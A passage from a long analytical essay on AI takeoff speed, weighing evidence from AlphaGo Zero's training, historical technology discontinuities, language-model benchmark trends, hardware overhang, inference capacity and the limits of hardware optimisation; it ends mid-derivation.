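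Its rating rose from about 2,400 at hour 15 to about 4,000 at hour 40. Greenblatt puts 2,400 at roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player, and 4,000 somewhat above the best. The system gained an average of 64 points an hour, more than chess programs gained in an average year. At those ratings, the hour-15 version would win about one game in 10,000 against the hour-40 version.

Progress within a training run looks faster than progress across years of research for several reasons. If AI research did move at the speed of a training run, a takeoff could take only a weekend.

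Most obviously, the 25 hours leave out the years DeepMind took to get the method, code and chips it had at hour 0. The hour-15 version was also never a finished program, and outsiders could compare AlphaGo Zero only with finished programs. The best of those, AlphaGo Master, won 11 of 100 games against it. The gap between these two finished programs, nine months apart, was therefore far smaller than the gap between two versions a day apart in the same training run.

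A training run also increases its total calculations proportionally faster than a whole field can. By hour 40, AlphaGo Zero had used 2.7 times as many calculations as by hour 15. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute for current AI grows fifteenfold a year, and at that rate the same increase takes a little over four months. Proportional growth also slows within a run. The tenfold increase from hour 4 to hour 40 takes a day and a half, while the next tenfold increase takes fifteen days.

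Four months would still be a very quick crossing, but a team with only 15 hours for training would have planned for that and got a better program than the half-trained version that existed at hour 15. Developers choose a network's size for the strength they want at the end, and a smaller network might have reached 2,400 with fewer calculations. They also usually make smaller adjustments to the network towards the end of a run, which often improves it, and a half-trained version misses this improvement. The real increase in compute between the two levels is therefore probably more than 2.7-fold.

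DeepMind's second run somewhat supports this. It used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days. It ended up much stronger, but Greenblatt thinks it needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. A naive reading of the first run's curve gives about four standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. Greenblatt's range of two to four allows for some of these distortions but is still well above the 1.2 he expects for AI as it matches top professionals.

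### Jumps in other technologies

Games are a small sample, so AI Impacts also looked for jumps in the history of technology generally. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what people would expect from the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that arrived at once. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity.

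The researchers studied 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, produced by 63 events. They called a discontinuity *large* if it was worth at least a hundred years, and *robust* if it clearly departed from the earlier trend. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
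- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones

Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. The chess trend was smooth from 1984 to 2018, and its most noticeable jump, in about 2007, was worth only four or five years of progress. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network famous for its advance in labelling photographs, was a few years ahead of a trend that had only two years of data.

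Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the average trend had a large, robust discontinuity in about 0.1% of years, but that these discontinuities supplied about 14% of its total progress. The 14% seems the more relevant base rate for takeoff, because the argument is about whether AI reaches human level in a jump, whatever year that happens.

Even 14% is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Twelve of their 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 technologies with big discontinuities in a separate set of 50, and assumes that a third of those would prove large and robust after closer study. That gives 4 out of 50, which the author suspects is still too high.

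The results also depend on the measure and the assumed trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fitted the earlier growth of naval ships better.

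A bigger problem with applying the study to AI is that it measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Before the pyramids, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from 5 metres to 13, so a century of progress added about 11 centimetres. A decade of progress in AI is a vastly larger change. At Greenblatt's rates, AI needs about three and a half years to go from the middle of a large profession to the level of its best member. Even if AI made all of that progress in one step, the jump would fall below the study's ten-year threshold. The absence of ten-year jumps in chess and image recognition is therefore only weak evidence against the kind of jump a sharp takeoff needs. The sample also omits Go, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* acknowledges that the group had not investigated whether AlphaZero, a successor to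 AlphaGo Zero that plays several games, was a discontinuity.

Some patterns in the data may be more useful than the base rates. Sixteen of the trends were for product features that are good to have but are not the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits Christiano's view that progress is steadier on whatever people are trying hardest to improve, though Grace leaves open whether effort makes a trend smoother.

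Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a sudden record. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later, but it could not fly far enough to compete with them. Aeroplanes gradually improved in both speed and range, and the first to cross the Atlantic without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Earlier aeroplanes had not affected the record for the fastest crossing, but anyone following their speed and range could have predicted that an aeroplane would break it. AI could enter a profession in a similar way if it needs several abilities at once to do the whole job.

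Discontinuities also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace warns that this was a quick observation and needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would give reason to expect faster progress afterwards. Something like this has since happened with language models.

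### Language models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes of pace on four measures:

- **The Epoch Capabilities Index**, which combines results from many tests.
- **METR's time horizon**, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI, and Epoch uses the logarithm of its figures, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.
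- **A mathematics index**, built from several sets of problems.
- **An index based on WeirdML**, a test in which models write machine-learning programs with only five attempts and no outside tools.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. To test them as forecasts, it fitted each one to the data up to a certain point, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is better than comparing how closely the curves fit all the data, since a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

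Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, forecast those three best. There was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared in 2024, and progress since then has been about two to three times as fast as among ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on an exact growth rate.

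The change in pace probably matters more than the jump. If progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, a one-year-old predecessor is as far behind in ability as a two-and-a-half-year-old one used to be.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers have not trained their models for such restricted conditions, or perhaps because it had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. This makes both fields well suited to *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Progress may have accelerated less on work that is harder to check. Epoch also cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other changes in the same few months, including the use of more computing power to answer each question.

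FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist several days, seems to show a much larger change. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the model had also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

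There were plenty of steps in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for GPT-5 Pro, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The step from 38% to 97.6% looks like a jump, but percentages are a misleading way to measure it. Epoch's mathematics index uses a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

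*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))*

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When *a* is 1, a model succeeds about 5% of the time if its ability is three units below the question's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and 95% if its ability is three units above. A further three units of ability add less than five percentage points. A steadily improving model's score therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

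If the whole test is treated as one such question, going from 5% to 38% takes roughly 2.5 units and going from 38% to 97.6% takes roughly 4.2, which still suggests that progress sped up. But the test changed between those scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed another 7. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 62%. Relative to that maximum, the earlier scores of 5% and 38% become about 8% and 61%, and the two steps become about 2.9 and 3.2 units. This is the extreme case, since some of the faulty problems may have given credit for correct answers. Epoch had also given models ten times as many tokens to work with since November 2025, which makes the earliest scores harder to compare with later ones.

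FrontierMath is therefore better evidence of a steep trend than of a jump. Comparing only July 2025 with September 2026 shows a predecessor that could do almost nothing, but the scores from every few months in between show AI getting through the test. As with the quick crossing in the previous section, the whole change fits within the two years of a sharp takeoff, but earlier systems showed plenty of signs of it.

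A single score can also hide how uneven a system's abilities are. GPT-6 Astra had almost no room left to improve on one test, but *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that it scored 3% on another, which consists of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The other four AIs in that first round of testing scored zero.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from a test in which AI has to work out unfamiliar environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. If people had tested one model the first way and its successor the second way, they could have mistaken the effect of the software for a large gap between the models.

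Repeated tests under similar conditions are more informative. First Proof (2026), a project in which experts grade AI-written proofs for research problems in mathematics, found that OpenAI's model solved 7 out of 10 in October 2026, two more than in the previous round, while the cost fell from $117 to $36. The problems were new each time and ten is a small sample, but on this measure the earlier model was not drastically weaker. Only 4 of the newer model's 10 solutions had adequate citations, so it still fell short of a careful mathematician in other parts of the job.

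AlphaGo Zero was uneven in a similar way. Beginners at Go soon learn about *ladders*, sequences of captures that can run across the whole board. Although AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, it learned ladders only much later in training, after many things that people find more advanced.

### Investment and use before human-level ability

Companies have invested heavily in AI, and people have used it widely, while it was still worse than skilled people at much of their work. This fits Christiano's argument. One would expect less investment and less use if the predecessors of human-level AI were going to be nearly useless.

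Greenblatt counts the early investment as roughly a 2:1 update towards gradualism, meaning he thinks it was about twice as likely to happen if takeoff will be gradual as if it will be sharp. Someone who began with a 50% chance of a sharp takeoff would now give it about 33%, while someone who began at 90% would still be at about 82%.

A modest update seems right, since Yudkowsky's view left room for heavy investment before a sharp takeoff. Investment is also partly a bet on future systems, so investors might pay a lot for a weak system if they expected a much stronger successor. Wide use is better evidence in this respect, because people who keep using a system presumably already find it useful. But a system can be useful to millions of people yet far weaker than the first one that can do all of their work.

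## Spare computers when the software first works

In a hardware overhang, computers are already plentiful when the software first works. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with software being ready before hardware is cheap. In that case, the first powerful AI would be very expensive to run and would stay rare until computers improved.

The size of an overhang is a ratio:

*overhang = calculations per second available / calculations per second that one copy needs*

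Suppose the computing power a developer can afford doubles every two years. If the software arrives two years after the developer could first have afforded to run one copy, the overhang is 2. If it arrives twenty years after, computing power has doubled ten times and the overhang is about 1,000.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from an argument that Hans Moravec and other AI researchers had made in various forms. According to this argument, cheap computers more powerful than a human brain will exist within a few decades, and people will probably write the software for human-level AI within another twenty years, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

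Critics usually attack the middle step, because people could have a powerful computer without knowing how to make it intelligent. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) summarises the evidence from a talk the two gave. Better hardware had helped a good deal in chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often brought bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. He suggests that the missing ideas have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't do what a thousand people do in ten years, partly because researchers often need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

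How sharp takeoff is depends largely on whether hardware or software is the bottleneck. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will appear on about the largest machine that researchers can afford. That will leave little computing power for more copies, so at first AI will grow only as fast as people can build more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will have kept improving long after it was good enough, so the developer can run many copies immediately. Takeoff should therefore be gradual if AI arrives early and sharp if it arrives late. Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth. Salamon (2011) similarly argues that if software is the bottleneck, there may already be enough hardware to run AI far faster than people think.

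Someone in an online discussion used this argument against the view that a takeoff would need repeated doublings of hardware. If AI arrives long after computers pass the minimum it needs, then either existing computers will be able to run large numbers of the early AIs, or the AIs' software will be inefficient and people will be able to improve it a lot. In both cases, AI can grow quickly without new hardware.

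The reply was that AI might need hardware nobody had built yet, made of neuron-like modules that physically connect to one another during training. The program for wiring them up might be fairly simple but take decades to find. This escapes the dilemma, because existing computers would be useless however many there were. So the ratio has to count only computers that can run this software as "available". Today's AI is a milder example, since it needs chips with a lot of fast memory and runs poorly on ordinary processors.

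AI since 2010 has looked more like the hardware-limited case. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers would have little reason to pay for this if only software were holding them back. But methods have improved too, and better methods need less hardware. Choosing between hardware and software as the bottleneck assumes that a given ability requires a fixed amount of hardware, which becomes available on a particular date. If hardware and methods improve together, developers reach that ability when the two are good enough in combination, and there is no particular reason to expect a thousandfold surplus of hardware at that point.

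The case for a late, sharp takeoff also has an internal tension. If progress depends on ideas that have to come one after another, suddenly adding a million AI researchers wouldn't speed it up a millionfold. Running the AI faster would help more than running extra copies, because the AI would get through the sequence sooner, but it would still have to wait for experiments.

### A slightly earlier system on the same computers

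Even a large overhang need not produce a jump. In a 2019 forum discussion, one participant argued that before any AI becomes very capable by using spare hardware, another with slightly worse algorithms or training data will use the same hardware and become slightly less capable. If there is room for 1,000 copies of either AI, the factor of 1,000 doesn't change the gap between them.

Another participant replied that the overhang argument is about conceptual breakthroughs. An AI built before the breakthrough would lack the idea needed to use the hardware well, and one built after it would itself be the system that jumped ahead. This is a good reply if the breakthrough comes all at once. If it comes as a dozen smaller improvements, each one leads to a system that uses the hardware a bit better than the last. So the disagreement is about how much a single idea can add, and the amount of spare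 hardware does not settle it.

Chess is one of the few fields where anyone has measured an overhang. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the LessWrong user hippke (2020) tested how well Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, would have played on old computers. It played about 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and against older programs. hippke imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions the program could examine, then used old benchmarks to work out which year's machines could examine that many.

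Stockfish 8 needed about 68 million instructions per second to play at a rating of 2,850, which was Kasparov's level. A personal computer with an Intel 486 chip could manage 70 million in 1994. IBM beat him in 1997 using a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. The better software was equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The desktop computers of 1994 could therefore have run a great many copies of a world-class chess player if anyone had had the program.

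A programmer in 1994 might not have been able to write the modern program. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, distinguishes software that is better in general from software that is better adapted to bigger computers. He also notes that some of the knowledge in modern programs came from playing or analysing very many games, which took more computing power than earlier programmers had. Developers tuned the program on later machines, so part of the gain was impossible until those machines existed.

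Memory is another complication, because hippke gave the simulated old computers as much memory as the new ones. In *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !*, a thread on a chess programming forum, one participant put Stockfish 11's rating at about 2,900 to 2,950 on a Pentium from the mid-1990s, which roughly agrees with the experiment. But another pointed out that 486-era computers had only about 4 to 8 megabytes of memory. Extra memory adds very little to Stockfish's strength, but the program has to fit in the memory available.

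*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) tried the reverse, running old software on a modern computer. It first matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which showed that it was worse but not by how much, so the paper then compared two versions of Stockfish. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, which means that the software became about 54% more efficient each year. Good home computers became about eight times as fast over the same period. Giving the old version that much extra speed closed only 30% to 50% of the gap, so better software explains the other 50% to 70%. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the split might differ in longer ones.

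A commenter on the original experiment observed that progress in algorithms implies an overhang of this kind. Better software always shows that older computers could have done more. In chess, this did not cause a jump; the best programs improved gradually over decades, as programmers found better methods a few at a time and computers became faster. Stockfish 8 could have run on a machine more than twenty years old, but its immediate predecessors were not much weaker, as the first participant in the 2019 exchange would have expected.

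The result may not carry over well to neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, a program that uses one, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s computer, and some old machines could not have held a larger network. If human-level AI is similar, old computers will add less to the overhang than you would expect from how many there are.

### Whether developers would leave machines unused

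One critic of Bostrom's book objects that a hardware overhang requires researchers to leave money on the table. A promising AI would already be running on about as much hardware as anyone could plausibly supply. The critic finds it hard to believe that a project would spend years on primitive machines and then expand dramatically at the precise moment when the AI needed almost no further development. Extra machines also help only if developers can divide the work between them, and learning to do this may itself be a long research project. (This last problem is worse for a single AI that needs to think faster than for a large number of copies, which can work on separate tasks.)

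This assumes that people can tell which AI is promising. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that a slightly worse AI may well exist but turn out to be irrelevant, because a different AI had the exciting results that led a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. Plenty of hardware could then be available for a method that no funder has yet taken seriously.

That could still happen with an unfamiliar kind of AI. It seems much less likely with language models, because their developers have already decided to spend heavily on computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its annual compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. A company that spends this much has already looked hard for machines to buy or rent.

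### From training to running

Even if developers use every machine they can get, one overhang remains, because the machines that trained the model can run copies of it once training ends. Developers cannot use up this surplus beforehand, since they need the machines until the model is finished.

Consider a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train over 100 days. (Epoch AI puts the largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, at about five times that.) A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the machines perform 1.16 × 10^19 calculations a second. Suppose that the model uses 2 × 10^11 of its parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, for each token it writes. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, which makes 4 × 10^11 calculations per token. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone types, therefore needs 2 × 10^13 calculations a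 second. So:

*copies = 1.16 × 10^19 / (2 × 10^13) ≈ 580,000*

The real number would be lower, because chips are less efficient at writing text than at training. A model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Each fetch takes nearly a millisecond and produces one token for every user the rack is serving at the time. The calculations only start to take longer than moving the data when the rack serves about 870 users at once.

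That example assumes requests of 8,000 tokens. On longer requests, each token takes more calculations and the chips must fetch more stored data about the text so far. Epoch AI fitted its estimates to real tests, in which the chips achieved about 65% of their stated calculating speed and 30% of their stated memory speed. If the model in the first example is a tenth as efficient at writing as in training, the training machines can run 58,000 copies instead of 580,000.

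This may look like a recipe for a sharp takeoff, since one day there is no human-level AI and soon afterwards there are 58,000. But weaker models benefit in the same way. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text the model learns from, and running it takes two per parameter for each token it writes. The number of parameters cancels out:

*copies = 3 × tokens of training text / (seconds of training × tokens per second per copy)*

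A model with a tenth as many parameters, trained on the same text in the same time, would need a tenth of the machines to train. Those machines could run as many copies of it as the larger model's machines could run of the larger model. The number of copies rises with the amount of training text. If training compute grows fivefold a year and developers split the increase equally between parameters and text, the amount of text grows each year by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2. If the machines that trained this year's model could run 580,000 copies of it at full efficiency, those that trained last year's could run about 260,000 copies of that model.

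The copies' abilities might change more abruptly. If a model makes a serious mistake in most long tasks, someone has to check everything it does, and 260,000 copies of it may be of little use. If its successor can finish the same tasks unaided, 580,000 copies are a large workforce. The difference would come mainly from the model's reliability, and the overhang would magnify its effect.

### Computing power in 2026

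A developer might also obtain machines beyond its own training cluster. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if all of them had been running a model like Kimi K2.6, they could have generated 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of AI agents on long jobs. If each copy of the model generated 50 tokens a second, the chips could have run between 10 million and 400 million copies at once, or about 3 to 118 per chip.

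The potential number of copies is also growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. In November 2026, it reported that capacity to run agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that the agent measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, each year's delay in the software would multiply the number of copies the world's chips could run by 4.6. Shulman and Sandberg had far slower hardware progress in mind in 2010.

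Most of this hardware is already busy, though. Epoch AI puts demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year while supply grows 3.4-fold. Even if supply were 20 billion tokens a second and demand 4 billion, the fivefold surplus would disappear in about a year and a half. For long requests, the higher estimate of demand is already eight times the supply. These figures are uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models in use are. But prices also suggest a shortage, since the cost of renting AI chips had risen about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

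There is some slack. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes time. (An H100-equivalent, as Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* defines it, compares chips by their stated maximum speed, so it takes no account of how well people use them.)

Some of the chips that companies have installed are idle much of the time. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports on surveys of 385 people, mostly at organisations with at least 100 employees, in which 79% of respondents said their AI chips were idle at least half the time. Many companies had bought chips because they feared a shortage, then found that their staff preferred the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which could not be run on the companies'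 own machines. Some had kept capacity in reserve for busy periods. Stevens (2026), in *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*, relays a similar complaint from ScaleOps, a vendor with an interest in the problem.

The 79% is a share of respondents, not of chips, and a few very large companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If everyone else's chips were idle half the time, about 15% of the total would be spare. The figure could be higher, since customers also leave rented chips idle, but it would still be far short of a factor of 100.

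Waste in busy data centres adds little spare computing capacity. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of the power goes into AI work, with failures and restarts taking another 10%. If operators could put all of the power into useful work, they would get 1.7 times as much done.

A developer could get more computing power by taking over machines that other people are using. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power together used less than half. If OpenAI had somehow obtained all the world's running AI computing power, its supply would have grown sevenfold to tenfold. Its usual growth, which Epoch AI estimates at about fourfold a year, would produce about the same increase in a year and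 a half.

A shortage would not necessarily prevent this. If one chip could do the work of even three skilled people, the developer could afford to pay much more for it than most current users can. But if the systems just before human-level AI were nearly as useful, their developers would have started to outbid everyone else earlier, and much of the switch would have happened before human-level AI arrived. Epoch AI thinks something like this has begun, with OpenAI and Anthropic increasing their computing power faster than the rest of the industry.

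## What hardware optimisation can yield

A developer that cannot get more chips can try to get more out of the ones it has. How far this goes depends on what makes up the cost of training an AI:

*cost = calculations needed × price of a chip per second / (chip's stated maximum speed × utilisation)*

*Utilisation* is the number of useful calculations a chip performs per second, divided by its stated maximum. The formula allows four kinds of saving. Hardware optimisation mainly raises utilisation. Algorithmic efficiency reduces the calculations needed. Better data also reduces them, since a model learns more from a good textbook than from the same amount of advertising. One way to get better data is *distillation*, training a small, cheap model on the outputs of a larger, better one. Better chips have a higher maximum speed for their price.

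People often confuse higher hardware utilisation with greater algorithmic efficiency. In the 2014 reading group, the participant who expected software optimisation to make an AI a thousand times faster gave the example of a special algorithm for matrices made up mostly of zeros. Such an algorithm improves algorithmic efficiency, because it skips most of the multiplications. Utilisation alone could rise a thousandfold only if the first version of the AI ran its chips at 0.1% of their maximum speed or less.

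### How the main optimisations work

Chips can calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from their main memory, and many hardware optimisations are ways of dealing with this.

One way is to rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chip so that they move less data. Language models rely on a step called *attention*, which compares the tokens of a text with one another. For a text of 8,000 tokens, that makes a table of 64 million scores, or 128 megabytes at two bytes each, and a model works out many such tables. A simple program writes the table to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into proportions, writes it out again, and reads it once more to use it. FlashAttention, a well-known rewrite, splits the table into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory beside the calculating circuits, and finishes with each block before starting the next. The difficulty is that the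 proportions depend on the sum of a whole row, which the program doesn't know yet. It therefore keeps a running total for each row and rescales its earlier results whenever the total changes. The answer is the same apart from rounding, and the full table never goes to main memory. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reports that the first version of FlashAttention made some training set-ups about three times as fast, and others less. (Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to sort the gains in language models by kind.)

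Engineers can also store numbers less precisely. A chip can fetch twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones, and many chips also multiply them faster. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) puts the usual speed-up at twofold on older Nvidia chips and 4.4-fold on the newer Rubin chips. Using 8-bit numbers increases rounding error, because 8 bits allow only 256 values. Engineers limit the damage by rescaling groups of numbers to make good use of those values and by keeping the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

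A large model also needs many chips at once, and they can easily end up waiting for one another. Suppose an engineer divides a model's layers into stages and gives each stage to a different chip. The second chip can't start until the first has passed on its results. If the engineer cuts each batch of text into pieces and sends them through one after another, then:

*share of time idle = (stages − 1) / (pieces + stages − 1)*

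With eight stages and an undivided batch, each chip is idle 87.5% of the time. Cutting the batch into eight pieces reduces this to 47%, and cutting it into 56 reduces it to 11%. Engineers can also run several copies of the model on different text, or split a single large multiplication between chips. Both methods require the chips to exchange results, which good software does while other calculations are still running. All of this gets harder as the number of chips grows.

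Two more optimisations apply mainly to running a model. One is *batching*, which means serving many users together so that they share each fetch of the model's parameters, as the rack running Kimi K2.6 does.

The other is to have a small model draft the next few tokens. A large model writes only one token at a time, but it can check several drafted tokens in one pass. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects and then adds one of its own. If it accepts each token with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a draft of *n* tokens gives:

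*average tokens per pass = (1 − p^(n+1)) / (1 − p)*

With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, the large model produces about 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. The real speed-up is smaller because drafting also takes time. It also depends on the chips having spare computing capacity while they wait for memory, and batching uses up that capacity. A developer that already batches enough users' requests to fill its chips will gain much less from drafting, so multiplying the two gains would overstate the total.

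### The ceiling on utilisation

If 10,000 chips each ran at their stated maximum of 10^15 calculations a second, together they would perform 10^19 calculations a second and finish a training run of 10^26 calculations in 10 million seconds.

| Utilisation | Length of the training run |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5,787 days, or nearly 16 years |
| 40% | 289 days |
| 60% | 193 days |
| 100% | 116 days |

A developer at 40% utilisation can therefore gain at most a factor of 2.5. In practice it will gain less, because chips always spend some time waiting for data or for one another. Reaching 60% would give a 1.5-fold gain.

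At Greenblatt's rates, even the full 2.5-fold gain would equal only about four months of ordinary growth in effective compute, or half a standard deviation of ability.

A developer who starts carelessly has more to gain from optimisation. Byrnes guesses that, with the same hardware and training set-up, it could make an early, slapdash version about 20 times as efficient. Many months later, after engineers had made the easy improvements, perhaps a threefold gain would remain. A twentyfold gain is equivalent to raising utilisation from 2% to 40%, or to about thirteen months of growth at Greenblatt's rates. These figures are rough, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. But his main point, that such gains can't keep multiplying by ten every two years, doesn't depend on them, because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and a stored number needs at least one bit.

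Lower precision raises the overall ceiling above 2.5-fold, because a chip's maximum speed is higher for shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits to one would cut the data to a sixteenth of its size, though such coarse rounding tends to make a model worse. There may also be more room for improvement in running models than in training them. In the tests that Epoch AI used to estimate how many copies today's chips could run, the chips reached only about 30% of their stated memory speed, which leaves up to a 3.3-fold gain where memory is the bottleneck.

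Keeping utilisation steady can take a lot of engineering. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company at 60% utilisation buys more chips, the extra communication between them lowers utilisation to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. They have made the software 1.5 times as efficient on the new cluster, but an outsider comparing one year with the next sees only that the company has more chips. Each new cluster or generation of chips creates some work of this kind, but it seldom creates a thousandfold gain for somebody to find later.

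### Savings with no such limit in sight

The other three kinds of saving have no comparable known limit. For algorithmic efficiency, some minimum number of calculations must be needed to produce a given ability, but nobody knows what it is. Current methods could use ten times that many or a million times.

Better data can greatly reduce the calculations needed to train a model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute that went into BERT. This technique, called distillation, reduces the compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has, but doesn't in itself produce a higher one. Filtering data is limited by the amount of good text in the existing stock, though developers can add to it by paying experts to write new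 material or by having AI generate it.

Chips improve more steadily. Byrnes cites an Epoch AI estimate that calculations per dollar rise about 30% a year, or roughly sixfold in seven years. But new chips take years to design and manufacture, so a takeoff that lasts days or months would have to rely on existing ones.

### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

If most of the possible savings are in methods and data, it matters how large those savings have been. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or nearly three times as efficient each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the discoveries that could explain this gain and found surprisingly little.

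They trained small models with and without individual improvements, such as a better way of representing word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the savings must partly overlap. Adding published estimates for three changes they didn't test (using only part of the network for each token, better data, and better ways of cutting text into tokens) brought the total to about 76, which was still short of 22,000 by a factor of 290.

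Their explanation is that some improvements are *scale-dependent*, meaning that they save a larger factor the more compute a developer uses. Suppose that a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) with the old method and *C*^(−*b*) with the new one, where *C* is the compute used to train it. Setting the two errors equal gives:

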